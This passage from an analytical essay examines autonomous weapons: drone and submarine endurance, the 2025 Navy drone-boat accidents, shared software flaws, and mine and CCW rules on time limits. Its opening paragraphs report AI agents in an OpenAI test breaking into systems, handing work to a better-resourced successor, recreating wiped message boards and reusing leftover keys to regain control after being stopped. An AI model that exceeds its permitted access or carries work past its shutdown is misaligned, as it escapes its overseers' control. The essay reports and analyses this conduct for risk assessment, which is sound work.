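An agent that never gives up will almost certainly go out of bounds if its budget is large enough, so a smaller budget makes much more difference than it would for an agent that gives up readily. OpenAI now plans to reward its models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which would raise *g*. Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into the formula. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations and found that none reported all the data needed, and 79 didn't distinguish an agent that ran out of budget from one that failed.

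The formula covers one agent working alone, but at OpenAI one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others, and agents could also pass on unfinished work. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, which Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes as a handover to a "better-resourced successor". The first agent had neither copied itself nor obtained more computing power, but its project continued beyond its own budget, so a handover between software agents can serve the same purpose as refuelling.

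Stopping the agents did not undo everything they had done, either. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of a system. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected service on 5 and 6 July, but agents running the same research model had created new ones by 8 July. Removing one instance left the tendency in all the others, as it would with a fault shared by many identical missiles.

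In one respect, though, software in a data centre is easier to stop than a Harpy or a jammed drone. OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on and could end the tests once it understood what was happening. It did not report any attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown, although some had enough control of its systems that they might have been able to interfere. The delay came mainly because people did not know what the agents were doing. Investigators were still working out parts of what had happened when Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in.

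## Long-endurance vehicles and large drone fleets

Most of the weapons described so far stop within hours of launch, but some newer military vehicles can travel for weeks or months without a crew, and a few run on sunlight or a nuclear reactor. Small attack drones still run only briefly, but armies buy them by the thousand, and one software flaw can affect them all at once. Both cases weaken the argument that limited endurance contains the damage.

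### Submarines, ships and aircraft that run for weeks

The table gives the main examples. Most of the figures are claims by governments or manufacturers.

| Vehicle | Endurance or range | Armament | Status in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, US submarine | About 6,500 nautical miles | Can lay mines on the seabed | Still in development |
| Ghost Shark, Australian submarine | Long, but no published figure | Up to 12 mines, or small attack drones | First delivery in January 2026 |
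| Sea Hunter, US ship | Over 2,000 nautical miles on one autonomous passage in 2026 | None announced | Took part in a Pacific exercise in 2026 |
| Seahawk, US ship | Months | None when delivered in 2021; now undisclosed | Sailed with an aircraft carrier in autumn 2026 |
| Zephyr, European solar aircraft | 67 days | None | Record flight in 2025 |
| Burevestnik, Russian nuclear-powered missile | 14,000 km claimed in one test | Nuclear warhead | Test flight in October 2025 |
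| Poseidon, Russian nuclear-powered torpedo | Thousands of kilometres claimed | Nuclear warhead | Test run in October 2025 |

All of these can steer themselves for long periods. Nothing public shows that any of them chooses its own targets.

The Ghost Shark submarine could extend the reach of weapons that have little endurance. In October 2026 Australia announced that it would be able to launch swarms of Altius drones, which can act as loitering munitions, according to Defense Daily's *Australia Unveils New Anduril Ghost Shark UUV Payloads*. Libertad Digital's *Australia arma sus drones submarinos Ghost Shark* (2026) reports that each drone carries up to 4 kg of explosive and has a range of 160 to more than 440 km, depending on the version. An Altius runs out of power within hours, but the submarine can first carry it to a distant coast, so the drone's endurance limits only the last part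 of the journey. Australia plans to buy several dozen Ghost Sharks.

Ghost Shark's endurance is hard to establish. Manufacturers' Monthly's *Navy awards Aundril $1.7bn Ghost Shark contract* says only that its electric drive allows long deployments without surfacing. The submarine has left the prototype stage, and Sözcü's *Mürettebatsız yeni silah 'hayalet köpekbalığı' sahaya iniyor* reports that Ghost Sharks were exercising off Southern California with American and British forces in October 2026. Boeing's Orca has a published range of 6,500 nautical miles, which would take about 90 days to cover at three knots.

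Submarines are also hard to call back, because radio waves don't travel far through seawater. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, describe the ocean as a natural jammer and say navies have prioritized autonomous submarines for this reason. One of their examples, the Israeli submarine-hunter BlueWhale, operates for two to four weeks and has a satellite link, but such links work only when an antenna is above the water. If an uncrewed submarine comes up for messages once a day, its operators may have to wait 24 hours to correct a fault, much longer than a Harpy with nine hours of fuel could stay in the air.

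A surface ship can stay in radio contact. Seahawk, a 42-metre vessel built by the American company Leidos, can switch to other communications paths if its main link fails and can navigate without GPS, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026). Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the harder problem that the ship in command may sink. Backup radios would then help only if another ship were ready to take over.

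Uncrewed ships like Seahawk, which the US Navy has deployed with a carrier, can carry powerful weapons. Ranger, another uncrewed ship in the Navy's trials, fired an SM-6 missile in 2021. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) quotes the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, as saying of Seahawk's deployment, "Imagine having more guns out there," but his remark doesn't establish that Seahawk itself is armed.

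Seahawk is also an exception to the assumption that a weapon can't refuel. The Navy released pictures in September 2026 of the destroyer USS Chafee practising refuelling with it at sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. A crew still has to supply the fuel and could refuse if they knew something was wrong, but if they didn't know, they might keep a faulty ship running for months.

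Long endurance doesn't necessarily make a vehicle dangerous. The solar aircraft Zephyr stays up for months because it weighs only about 75 kg, and it can carry only a few kilograms of equipment. Skydweller, a much larger solar aircraft, can carry several hundred kilograms, but its flights in the US Navy's 2025 tests lasted about three days. Designers still have to trade endurance against payload, as Borsari pointed out in his CEPA article.

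### Russia's nuclear-powered weapons

A nuclear reactor mostly removes this trade-off. Russia says its Burevestnik cruise missile, which has a small reactor in place of a fuel tank, flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Norwegian intelligence confirmed that Russia launched the missile from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, but no independent source has confirmed the distance. A week later Russia tested Poseidon, a torpedo about 20 metres long. President Putin said a submarine had launched it and it had run on its reactor for some time, but he did not say how long.

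A missile with a range of 14,000 km that went off course could in principle come down anywhere on about four-fifths of the Earth's surface. But it can attack only once, and the main reason to worry about it is the harm from that single attack, which is *h*, the large number in the first section's formula, *n* × *a* × *h*. A weapon doesn't need long endurance to do that much harm, since an ordinary ballistic missile can deliver a nuclear warhead in half an hour.

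Both weapons appear to go to destinations that people choose before launch, which would make them more like the stray aircraft described earlier than a Harpy. Nuclear weapons normally have safety devices to keep a crash from setting off the warhead, but a crash would still leave a damaged reactor wherever the missile landed. In August 2019 an explosion off Russia's White Sea coast killed at least five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. American officials said the Russians had been trying to recover a Burevestnik from the seabed, which would mean that the missile did its worst known harm after it had stopped operating.

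### Time at sea and time spent armed

The endurance of a ship or submarine includes travel time, but its risk of attacking a wrong target depends on how long it spends armed and searching, which may be a small part of the voyage.

Suppose an uncrewed ship spends 60 days (1,440 hours) at sea and has a fault that makes it attack a wrong target, on average, once every 1,000 hours that it searches with its weapons active. If the weapons are active for the whole voyage, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − e^(−1.44), or 76%. If commanders activate them for only 60 hours, in one area, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 6%. A navy can send a ship to sea for months and still keep the dangerous period short, provided that the weapons stay off when they should.

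But navigation can go wrong throughout the voyage. Leidos says its ships and software have completed more than 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation. If "safe" means without a serious accident, the accident rate could still be as high as one every 4,700 hours, at the 95% confidence level. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* that the Navy has ordered 30 medium-sized uncrewed ships. If each spent 90 days at sea, they would operate for a total of 64,800 hours and have about 14 serious accidents at that rate. The true rate may be far lower, but 14,000 hours is too short a record to show it.

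### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

An accident in California on 23 June 2025 began when a boat switched modes at the wrong time. The US Navy was testing Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot uncrewed boats made by BlackSea Technologies, as part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the most detailed account, from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

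Crewed boats were towing the GARCs out of the harbour. The GARCs' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one GARC a message that disabled the safety lock on that mode. The mode came on, and the software, made by the defence company L3Harris, began to follow an instruction to stay at least 80 metres from all other objects. The GARC sped away while still tied to its towboat, then swung from side to side in front of the boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water.

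The GARC then turned back and drove towards the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain of another towboat put his vessel between the GARC and the man in the water, and a third crew pulled him out. The incident lasted three minutes, and the man had no serious injuries.

The Navy's first explanation was vaguer. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a spokesperson for the Navy command involved, who blamed "an inadvertent command" for turning on the engine but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) reports that a source told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed. The two explanations are compatible, because the operator made a mistake but the system accepted the command while the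 boat was under tow.

The accident combined a specification failure with a control failure. The GARC's rule of keeping 80 metres from everything is sensible in open water but impossible to follow on a towline, and the towboat's captain could not take control of the GARC. Limiting its endurance would not have helped, because it did its damage within minutes of being switched on. Engineers later addressed the cause directly by fitting a physical button to block accidental commands and making the boats display their current mode prominently.

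In a second accident about a month later, one drone boat stopped unexpectedly during a test and another ran into it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* describes a fast black boat, apparently a GARC, hitting a wave and riding over the front of a drifting grey one, apparently a Saronic Corsair. Officials had been trying to fix a software problem on the Corsair. The stopped boat was part of the danger because it had become an obstacle. Reuters' source again blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. The Pentagon suspended a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

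Neither boat was armed. Two test accidents are too few to estimate how often such boats fail, but they show that people nearby may be unable to stop one. According to Manson, Replicator's managers were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. On 17 July 2026 a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned ship, and it worked as intended, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). A few days earlier, American forces had used a Corsair in a real attack at Bandar Abbas in Iran. If a boat with a live warhead repeated the June 2025 accident, it might kill the towboat's captain.

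### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Short-lived weapons can do great harm if enough of them fail together. Scharre uses the term "aggregate damage potential" to mean the harm that all the weapons of one type could do if a shared flaw affected them at once.

A large program is practically certain to contain errors. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code for ordinary software, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most would be harmless. NASA removed practically all known errors from the space shuttle's software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and still took teams of engineers a great deal of work.

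Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If the failures are independent, as they might be if random defects in individual parts cause them, the army should expect about one failure. The chance of no failures is 37%, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million.

Now suppose that the whole risk comes from one flaw that all the weapons share, and that the conditions that trigger it arise in one launch out of every 1,000. In the other 999 launches nothing goes wrong, and in that one launch all 1,000 weapons attack the wrong targets. The average is

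1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1,

the same as before, but the worst case is now a realistic possibility. If the army makes 100 such launches, the chance that at least one of them ends in mass failure is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%.

The average therefore doesn't show what matters most to a commander or a neighbouring country, which is whether the mistaken attacks happen separately or all at once. A rescue service can cope with one explosion at a time. Governments have so far treated single stray drones as accidents, but would find it much harder to believe that several hundred simultaneous attacks were a mistake.

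Real weapons are likely to have both shared flaws and independent defects. If a shared flaw accounts for a tenth of each weapon's risk and independent defects account for the rest, a launch of 1,000 weapons still produces about one wrong attack on average, and the chance that all 1,000 fail together is 1 in 10,000.

Scharre contrasts this with human mistakes. People often respond differently to the same situation, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same error at the same moment. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but people with the same training and the same display are not independent safeguards. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same computer, and operators in different places reportedly mistook the same friendly jet for a missile.

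A shared flaw may also make weapons stop working, as the F-22s' computers did at the date line, rather than attack the wrong things. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike likewise crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airports and hospitals. A flaw can cause a mass attack on wrong targets only if it leaves the weapons able to fly, aim and explode. Errors in recognising targets or in the instructions about what to attack are the most likely to do that. An enemy who hacked the weapons could also look for a way to keep them working.

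### Staggered updates, mixed designs and small launches

An army can reduce this risk without changing how long each weapon flies. It can install new software on 50 weapons first and wait before updating the other 950. CrowdStrike sent its update to customers all at once, and after the crash it began to release such updates in stages.

Staggering works only if the flaw appears in the first group. If the flaw appears on 1% of flights and each of the 50 weapons makes ten test flights, the chance of seeing it at least once in those 500 flights is over 99%. But if it appears only under a kind of jamming that the enemy saves for a war, 500 peacetime flights won't reveal it. Testing a single weapon under the right conditions could reveal a shared flaw, whereas an army would need to test many weapons to find a random defect that affects one in 1,000.

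Using several designs limits how many weapons one flaw can affect. Suppose the army buys 100 weapons of each of ten designs, each design runs different software, and each group of 100 has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of failing together.

| Source of the risk | Average number of wrong attacks | Chance of at least one | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defects | 1 | 63% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
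| One flaw shared by all | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A separate flaw in each of ten designs | 1 | 1% | 1% | Practically zero |

Buying ten designs instead of one makes a group failure ten times as likely but a tenth as large. This is worthwhile if 1,000 wrong attacks would be much more than ten times as bad as 100.

Drones of different designs may still share faults. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, because different programmers found the same cases difficult. Drones from different makers may also use the same chip or open-source software. The V-BAT, an American drone, needs a computer equivalent to Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, and Russia's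 Lancet uses an older computer from the same family. The software in the Replicator tests was somewhat diverse, since L3Harris and another company, Anduril, had each written autonomy software for the GARC. But a fault in the boat itself would have affected boats running either company's software.

The army can also launch fewer weapons at a time. If it sends 50 and checks the results before it sends the next 50, a shared flaw causes at most 50 wrong attacks instead of 1,000. Smaller launches can be much less effective, though, because armies often launch many drones together to overwhelm defences. Suppose the enemy can shoot down 40 drones in any one attack. Twenty separate launches of 50 would get 200 drones through, while one launch of 1,000 would get 960 through. A commander who needs a mass attack therefore has a strong reason to launch all the drones together, even though a shared flaw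 would then do the most damage.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

People who fear large drone fleets often worry about ones that work perfectly. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film. In it, a salesman demonstrates palm-sized drones that recognise a person's face, fly at the forehead and set off a few grams of explosive. Unknown attackers then use swarms of them to kill politicians and students.

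The Future of Life Institute has since given a rough estimate of the cost. It supposes that a mass-produced drone of this kind could cost $100 and that half would succeed, which makes $200 per death, and it doubles this to $400 to allow for delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, and the institute thinks the drones could fit in one 40-foot shipping container. The container would have to hold 200,000 drones, leaving each about 335 cubic centimetres, or a cube with sides of 7 cm. A palm-sized drone could just about fit in that space if the container held nothing else.

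They argue that such drones would be weapons of mass destruction because one person could kill many people with very little support, whereas killing 100,000 people with rifles requires an obedient army. They also expect people to be more willing to use these drones than nuclear weapons, because buildings and land would survive and attackers could select victims by uniform, ethnic group or individual identity, which might help them justify the killing to themselves.

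Scharre replied to the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He accepted that much of the technology existed but thought the story depended on several implausible assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for mass killing and then fail to keep them away from terrorists, that the terrorists would be capable of a huge coordinated attack, and that nobody would have developed effective defences. Armed forces were already working on jammers, nets and other ways to stop small drones.

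Russell and three colleagues answered in the same magazine a month later. They thought the danger could arise without governments planning mass killing, because once manufacturers were producing such drones for armies, the drones would spread as other small arms have. They were also much less confident than Scharre about defences.

The disagreement over supply is partly about whether "supply" means chips alone or everything needed to build a fleet. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the chip used in drones of the V-BAT's class performs 100 trillion operations a second, while the American export limit at the time was 4,800 trillion. Restrictions on advanced AI chips would therefore do little to stop anyone building autonomous drones. But a small group would also need explosives, reliable assembly and testing for hundreds or thousands of drones, which is much harder to hide than buying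 chips. Scharre's doubts are more convincing for terrorists than for states, which can do all this openly.

The war in Ukraine has supplied evidence for both sides. Russia and Ukraine now build small attack drones in enormous numbers, and Russian pilots have used them to hunt civilians in Kherson. This undercuts Scharre's doubt that governments would mass-produce small drones that can kill individuals. But most FPV drones in Ukraine failed to reach their targets in early 2025, and people in Kherson have hung nets over streets. With drones at $500 each and a 30% success rate, the institute's method gives about $3,300 per death and $330 million for 100,000 deaths, assuming that each hit kills one person. A rich state could still afford this, but it is more than eight times the original estimate. Jamming would be less useful against the drones in the film than against most of those in Ukraine,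 because a drone that chooses its own victim doesn't need a radio link.

Nobody has publicly reported an attack like the one in the film. If one happened, the drones would be working as intended, because they would attack the people their users wanted dead.

Short battery life would hardly limit such an attack either. A drone that flies at 10 metres a second for ten minutes can cover 6 km, and its users can bring it that close in a van, much as Ukraine smuggled its drones close to Russian air bases. Each small drone can attack only once, but a user who wants 1,000 attacks can buy more than 1,000 drones. The endurance argument is about how long a misdirected weapon can keep going, so it doesn't address the fear that one person could launch many correctly directed weapons.

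The institute's authors have a further argument, about escalation. Suppose a war between human soldiers would kill *N* people and has a probability *p* of leading to a nuclear war that would kill *M*. Replacing the soldiers with autonomous weapons saves the *N* lives but raises the probability to *q*. On average, the replacement costs more lives than it saves if

*q* − *p* > *N* / *M*.

If autonomous weapons would save 50,000 soldiers' lives and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, raising the probability of nuclear war by only 0.005 percentage points would offset the lives saved. The inequality is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether autonomous weapons raise that probability at all, which nobody has measured. The proposed mechanism is plausible, and it is the same high-speed interaction between two sides' weapons that worries Sharkey. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that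 leaders may start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers will die, even if the weapons work well and spare civilians. However, a country might also back down more readily after losing machines than after losing soldiers, which would lower the risk.

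## Laws that limit how long a weapon stays dangerous

The weapons described so far stop when they run out of fuel, power or ammunition, and their makers have generally tried to make them last longer. Lawmakers have sometimes instead required weapons to become harmless after a set time. They began with mines, many of which need no power to stay dangerous and can kill people decades after the army that laid them has left.

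### Sea mines and torpedoes in 1907

At the start of the twentieth century, a typical naval mine was a floating metal case of explosives that went off when a ship's hull touched it. Navies anchored most of these mines to the seabed with cables but let others drift. Russia and Japan both laid mines off the Chinese coast in their war of 1904–05. At the 1907 peace conference in The Hague, China's delegate estimated that 500 to 600 Chinese civilians had died after their boats hit mines.

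The conference adopted a convention, whose text the US State Department's Office of the Historian publishes. It forbids:

- drifting mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them
- anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed

A mine drifting on a one-knot current travels less than 2 km in an hour but about 44 km in a day, so the one-hour rule keeps the danger close to where the mine was laid. An engineer could meet the rule by fitting a plug that dissolves in seawater, so that the mine floods and sinks.

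The torpedo rule was easy to apply to weapons that ran in a straight line and then sank. A modern homing torpedo may turn around and search again after it passes a ship. Its owners could argue that it has not missed until it runs out of power. On that reading, the rule would not make the torpedo harmless any sooner than its power supply already does.

The convention sets no specific time limit for anchored mines that stay in place. Countries at war promise only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless "within a limited time". Countries whose mines could not yet meet the rules had to convert them "as soon as possible". The convention also applies only if every country in the war has joined it.

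The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since. The convention also covers only mines that explode on contact, whereas modern "influence" mines respond to a ship's sound, magnetic field or pressure. The American CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy retired around 2001, could wait underwater for months, detect the sound of a submarine and launch a homing torpedo at it. Even so, the article finds that the convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind countries because countries generally follow them and accept them as law.

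Loose mines are still a danger. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, mines drifted across the Black Sea as far as the Bosphorus. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. That September, one of the mines blew a hole in a Romanian minesweeper, but nobody was hurt.

### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

A 1996 amendment to a protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limited how long some land mines can stay active. The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols each restrict a particular kind of weapon. The time limit applies mainly to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. These mines explode when a person touches or approaches them, and an army can't reliably fence them off in enemy territory, so they have to stop working on their own.

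The protocol requires each of these mines to have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows the mine up, and a self-deactivation mechanism, which permanently disables it when a part it needs, usually its battery, runs out. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet these limits. After 30 days, 1,000 of them remain. After 120 days, ten still work. The backup can therefore fail in only 1% of the mines that have not destroyed themselves, since

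0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Self-destruction removes the mine, but the explosion can hurt people nearby. Self-deactivation avoids the explosion and is more dependable, because every battery runs down eventually, but it leaves explosive on the ground. Deminers can't tell from the outside whether a battery is dead, so they have to treat all 1,000 remaining mines as live.

The two mechanisms can complement each other. If a mine's timer and detonator need the same battery, a dead battery that stops the timer also prevents the mine from exploding when someone steps on it.

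Armies may still use long-lasting anti-personnel mines under the protocol if they place them by hand and mark, fence and guard the minefield.

### Failure rates in Kuwait and Lebanon

In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines, most of them anti-tank, with timers set for between four hours and 15 days. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the Department of Defense put the failure rate at one in 10,000. That rate would have left about 12 mines, but a contractor who cleared only one of the seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield found nearly 2,000.

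Even if no other sector contained any, the failure rate was

2,000 / 118,000 ≈ 1.7%,

or about 170 times the claimed figure. The true rate was probably higher, because American forces used mines elsewhere too. Some of the mines may never have armed, though, and the claimed rate may not have included those. Oddly, a rate of 1.7% would comfortably meet the 30-day limit that governments set five years later. The Pentagon's claim was much stricter than the law and much further from the truth.

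Israel's M85 submunition failed more often in Lebanon in 2006 than in tests. An artillery shell releases dozens of these bomblets over a target, and if one does not explode on impact, a backup fuse is supposed to destroy it within seconds. Tests had suggested that only 1 or 2% would remain unexploded. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), written for the mine-clearance group Norwegian People's Aid, King, Dullum and Østern concluded that about 10% had remained unexploded in Lebanon.

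Tests often use munitions in good condition on firm, open ground, while many of the munitions used in Lebanon fell on slopes, soft soil or vegetation. The main and backup fuses can also fail together, because a bomblet that tumbles or catches on a branch may never arm, and then neither fuse can set it off.

A very low failure rate is also hard to prove. If testers try *n* mines and none fails, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p* when

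(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Testers need 29 mines to show that the rate is below 10%, about 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. Few armies would use up that many mines to check a manufacturer's claim.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions requires more than self-destruction to exempt a weapon from its ban. The weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than 4 kg, be able to detect and attack a single target, and have both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. These conditions limit the number of attacks a weapon can make as well as how long it stays dangerous, which makes sense if some of the timers will fail.

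### Countries leaving the mine ban

Many governments thought the 1996 protocol was too weak. The CCW works by consensus, so they negotiated separately and in 1997 adopted the Mine Ban Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

Five members near Russia have left the convention: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the convention does not provide for suspension or allow a country's withdrawal to take effect while that country is at war.

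The five countries that left are still parties to the 1996 protocol, so its time limits matter to them again. These limits can be expensive for a country that wants to block a border for years. Suppose an army needs 5,000 working mines in place for a year. It can lay 5,000 long-lasting mines once, behind a guarded fence. If it instead scatters mines that last 30 days, it needs about 12 batches, or 60,000 mines. At the highest failure rate the protocol allows, 6,000 of these would not destroy themselves, more than the total in the guarded minefield. But only about 60 would still work 120 days after the army laid the last batch, while nearly all of the long-lasting mines would.

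### Time limits for autonomous weapons

Like someone who lays a mine, the user of an autonomous weapon activates it without knowing exactly what it will hit. Many autonomous weapons also move, so lawmakers have considered limits on where they can operate as well as for how long.

The 2023 US directive limits an autonomous weapon's attacks to the time and area its commander intended, but it gives no figure. A nine-hour flight complies if the commander intended nine hours, and a 90-day voyage could in principle comply too. The directive also bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting its own targets if it loses contact with its operator. These rules are Pentagon policy, not law, so the revision that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could change them without a vote in Congress.

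The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended in 2021 that governments limit the duration, area and scale of each use. Its main concern is that a person should be able to judge whether a particular attack is lawful, and such a judgement can go out of date. Suppose a commander checks that there are no civilians in an area, and that there is a 5% chance in each later hour that some will arrive. After one hour the chance that the check is out of date is 5%, and after nine hours it is

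1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 37%.

The weapon may be working perfectly, so this is a reason for a time limit even if engineers could eliminate every malfunction.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes a similar point about targets. A civilian bus is a military target while it carries soldiers, but it may have gone back to civilian use by the time a weapon hits it. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and surrendering or wounded soldiers. The proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording close to the legal definition of an anti-personnel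 mine.

### The UN draft

A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), said governments should restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. It also called for a way to deactivate the weapons in time, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both. People would have to be involved in any significant change to a mission's limits, so a weapon could not extend its own time limit.

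Each of these measures guards against a different part of the problem.

| Measure in the December draft | What it restricts | When it gives little protection |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Time for finding wrong targets | The weapon makes mistakes within minutes |
| Area | Number of wrong targets in reach | Spoofing gives the weapon a false position |
| Number of attacks | Worst outcome for one weapon | One attack is a disaster, or many weapons share the fault |
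| Types of target | Kinds of object at risk | The weapon misidentifies objects |
| Deactivation | Time between noticing a fault and ending it | Nobody notices, or the radio link fails |

The draft said "should" rather than "must" for all of them, and it set no time limit like the one hour of 1907 or the 30 days of 1996.

It was also far from final. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another version in June, a draft report in July and a revised draft on 3 September. By July the text no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature, which the ICRC thought significantly weakened it. In September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should"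 might weaken obligations countries already had. The delegations were still negotiating the paragraphs on human control on the evening before the last day.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, Austria said at a meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. The December list of limits is therefore good evidence of what the experts considered, but not of what every government accepted.

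According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explained that the text defines the weapons it covers by what a weapon can do, not what its makers intended it for. He also distinguished between searching for a category of target and attacking a particular formation, in nearly the same way as the Pentagon directive. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control of a weapon.

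### What the November 2026 conference decided

The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed that the conference open negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, but the proposal failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference instead gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference set no legal limit on how long an autonomous weapon may operate.

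About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Any of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block a decision. The conference president said some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Russia had argued in September that existing law already covers these weapons, that they can reduce the harm war does, and that each country should decide how its own people control them.

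Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty is still possible. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down", though it goes further than the previous one, which only let the experts formulate elements of a possible instrument. But the countries that blocked a commitment to binding rules in 2026 will be able to do so again in 2028.

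Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as the governments that banned anti-personnel mines did. They have enough support, since the ICRC says that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations in October. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the main producers of these weapons. Recent withdrawals from the mine ban also suggest that members might leave if they felt threatened.

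### What a time limit has to specify

A three-hour limit is incomplete unless the rule also defines when the three hours start. The 1907 rule counted time from when the person who laid the mine stopped controlling it, and the 1996 rule counted from when the mine was in place. For a drone, the time could start at take-off, on arrival in the search area or at the last contact with the operator.

If a drone needs two hours to reach its search area, a three-hour limit gives it one hour to search when counted from take-off and three when counted from arrival. But if jamming pushes the drone off course, it may never reach the area, in which case a limit counted from arrival would never start. Such a limit therefore needs a second limit on the whole flight.

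The weapon should also have its own clock, because navigation satellites supply both time and position signals, and an enemy could falsify both. An area limit is harder to protect, because a drone that receives false signals may attack outside the permitted area while its computer places it inside. A time limit restricts the area even when the signals are false, since it limits how far the drone can fly.

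The rule must also cover what happens when the operator loses contact. The weapon could carry on, return home, hold fire until the link recovers or end its mission. One way to limit the risk is to make the weapon's permission to attack expire unless the operator renews it. The operator sends a renewal by radio every few minutes, and the weapon stops attacking if none arrives for 30 minutes. This is essentially the 1907 rule for drifting mines with a shorter time limit. In the earlier Harpy example, stopping after half an hour instead of nine hours cut the chance of a wrong attack from 83% to about 10%.

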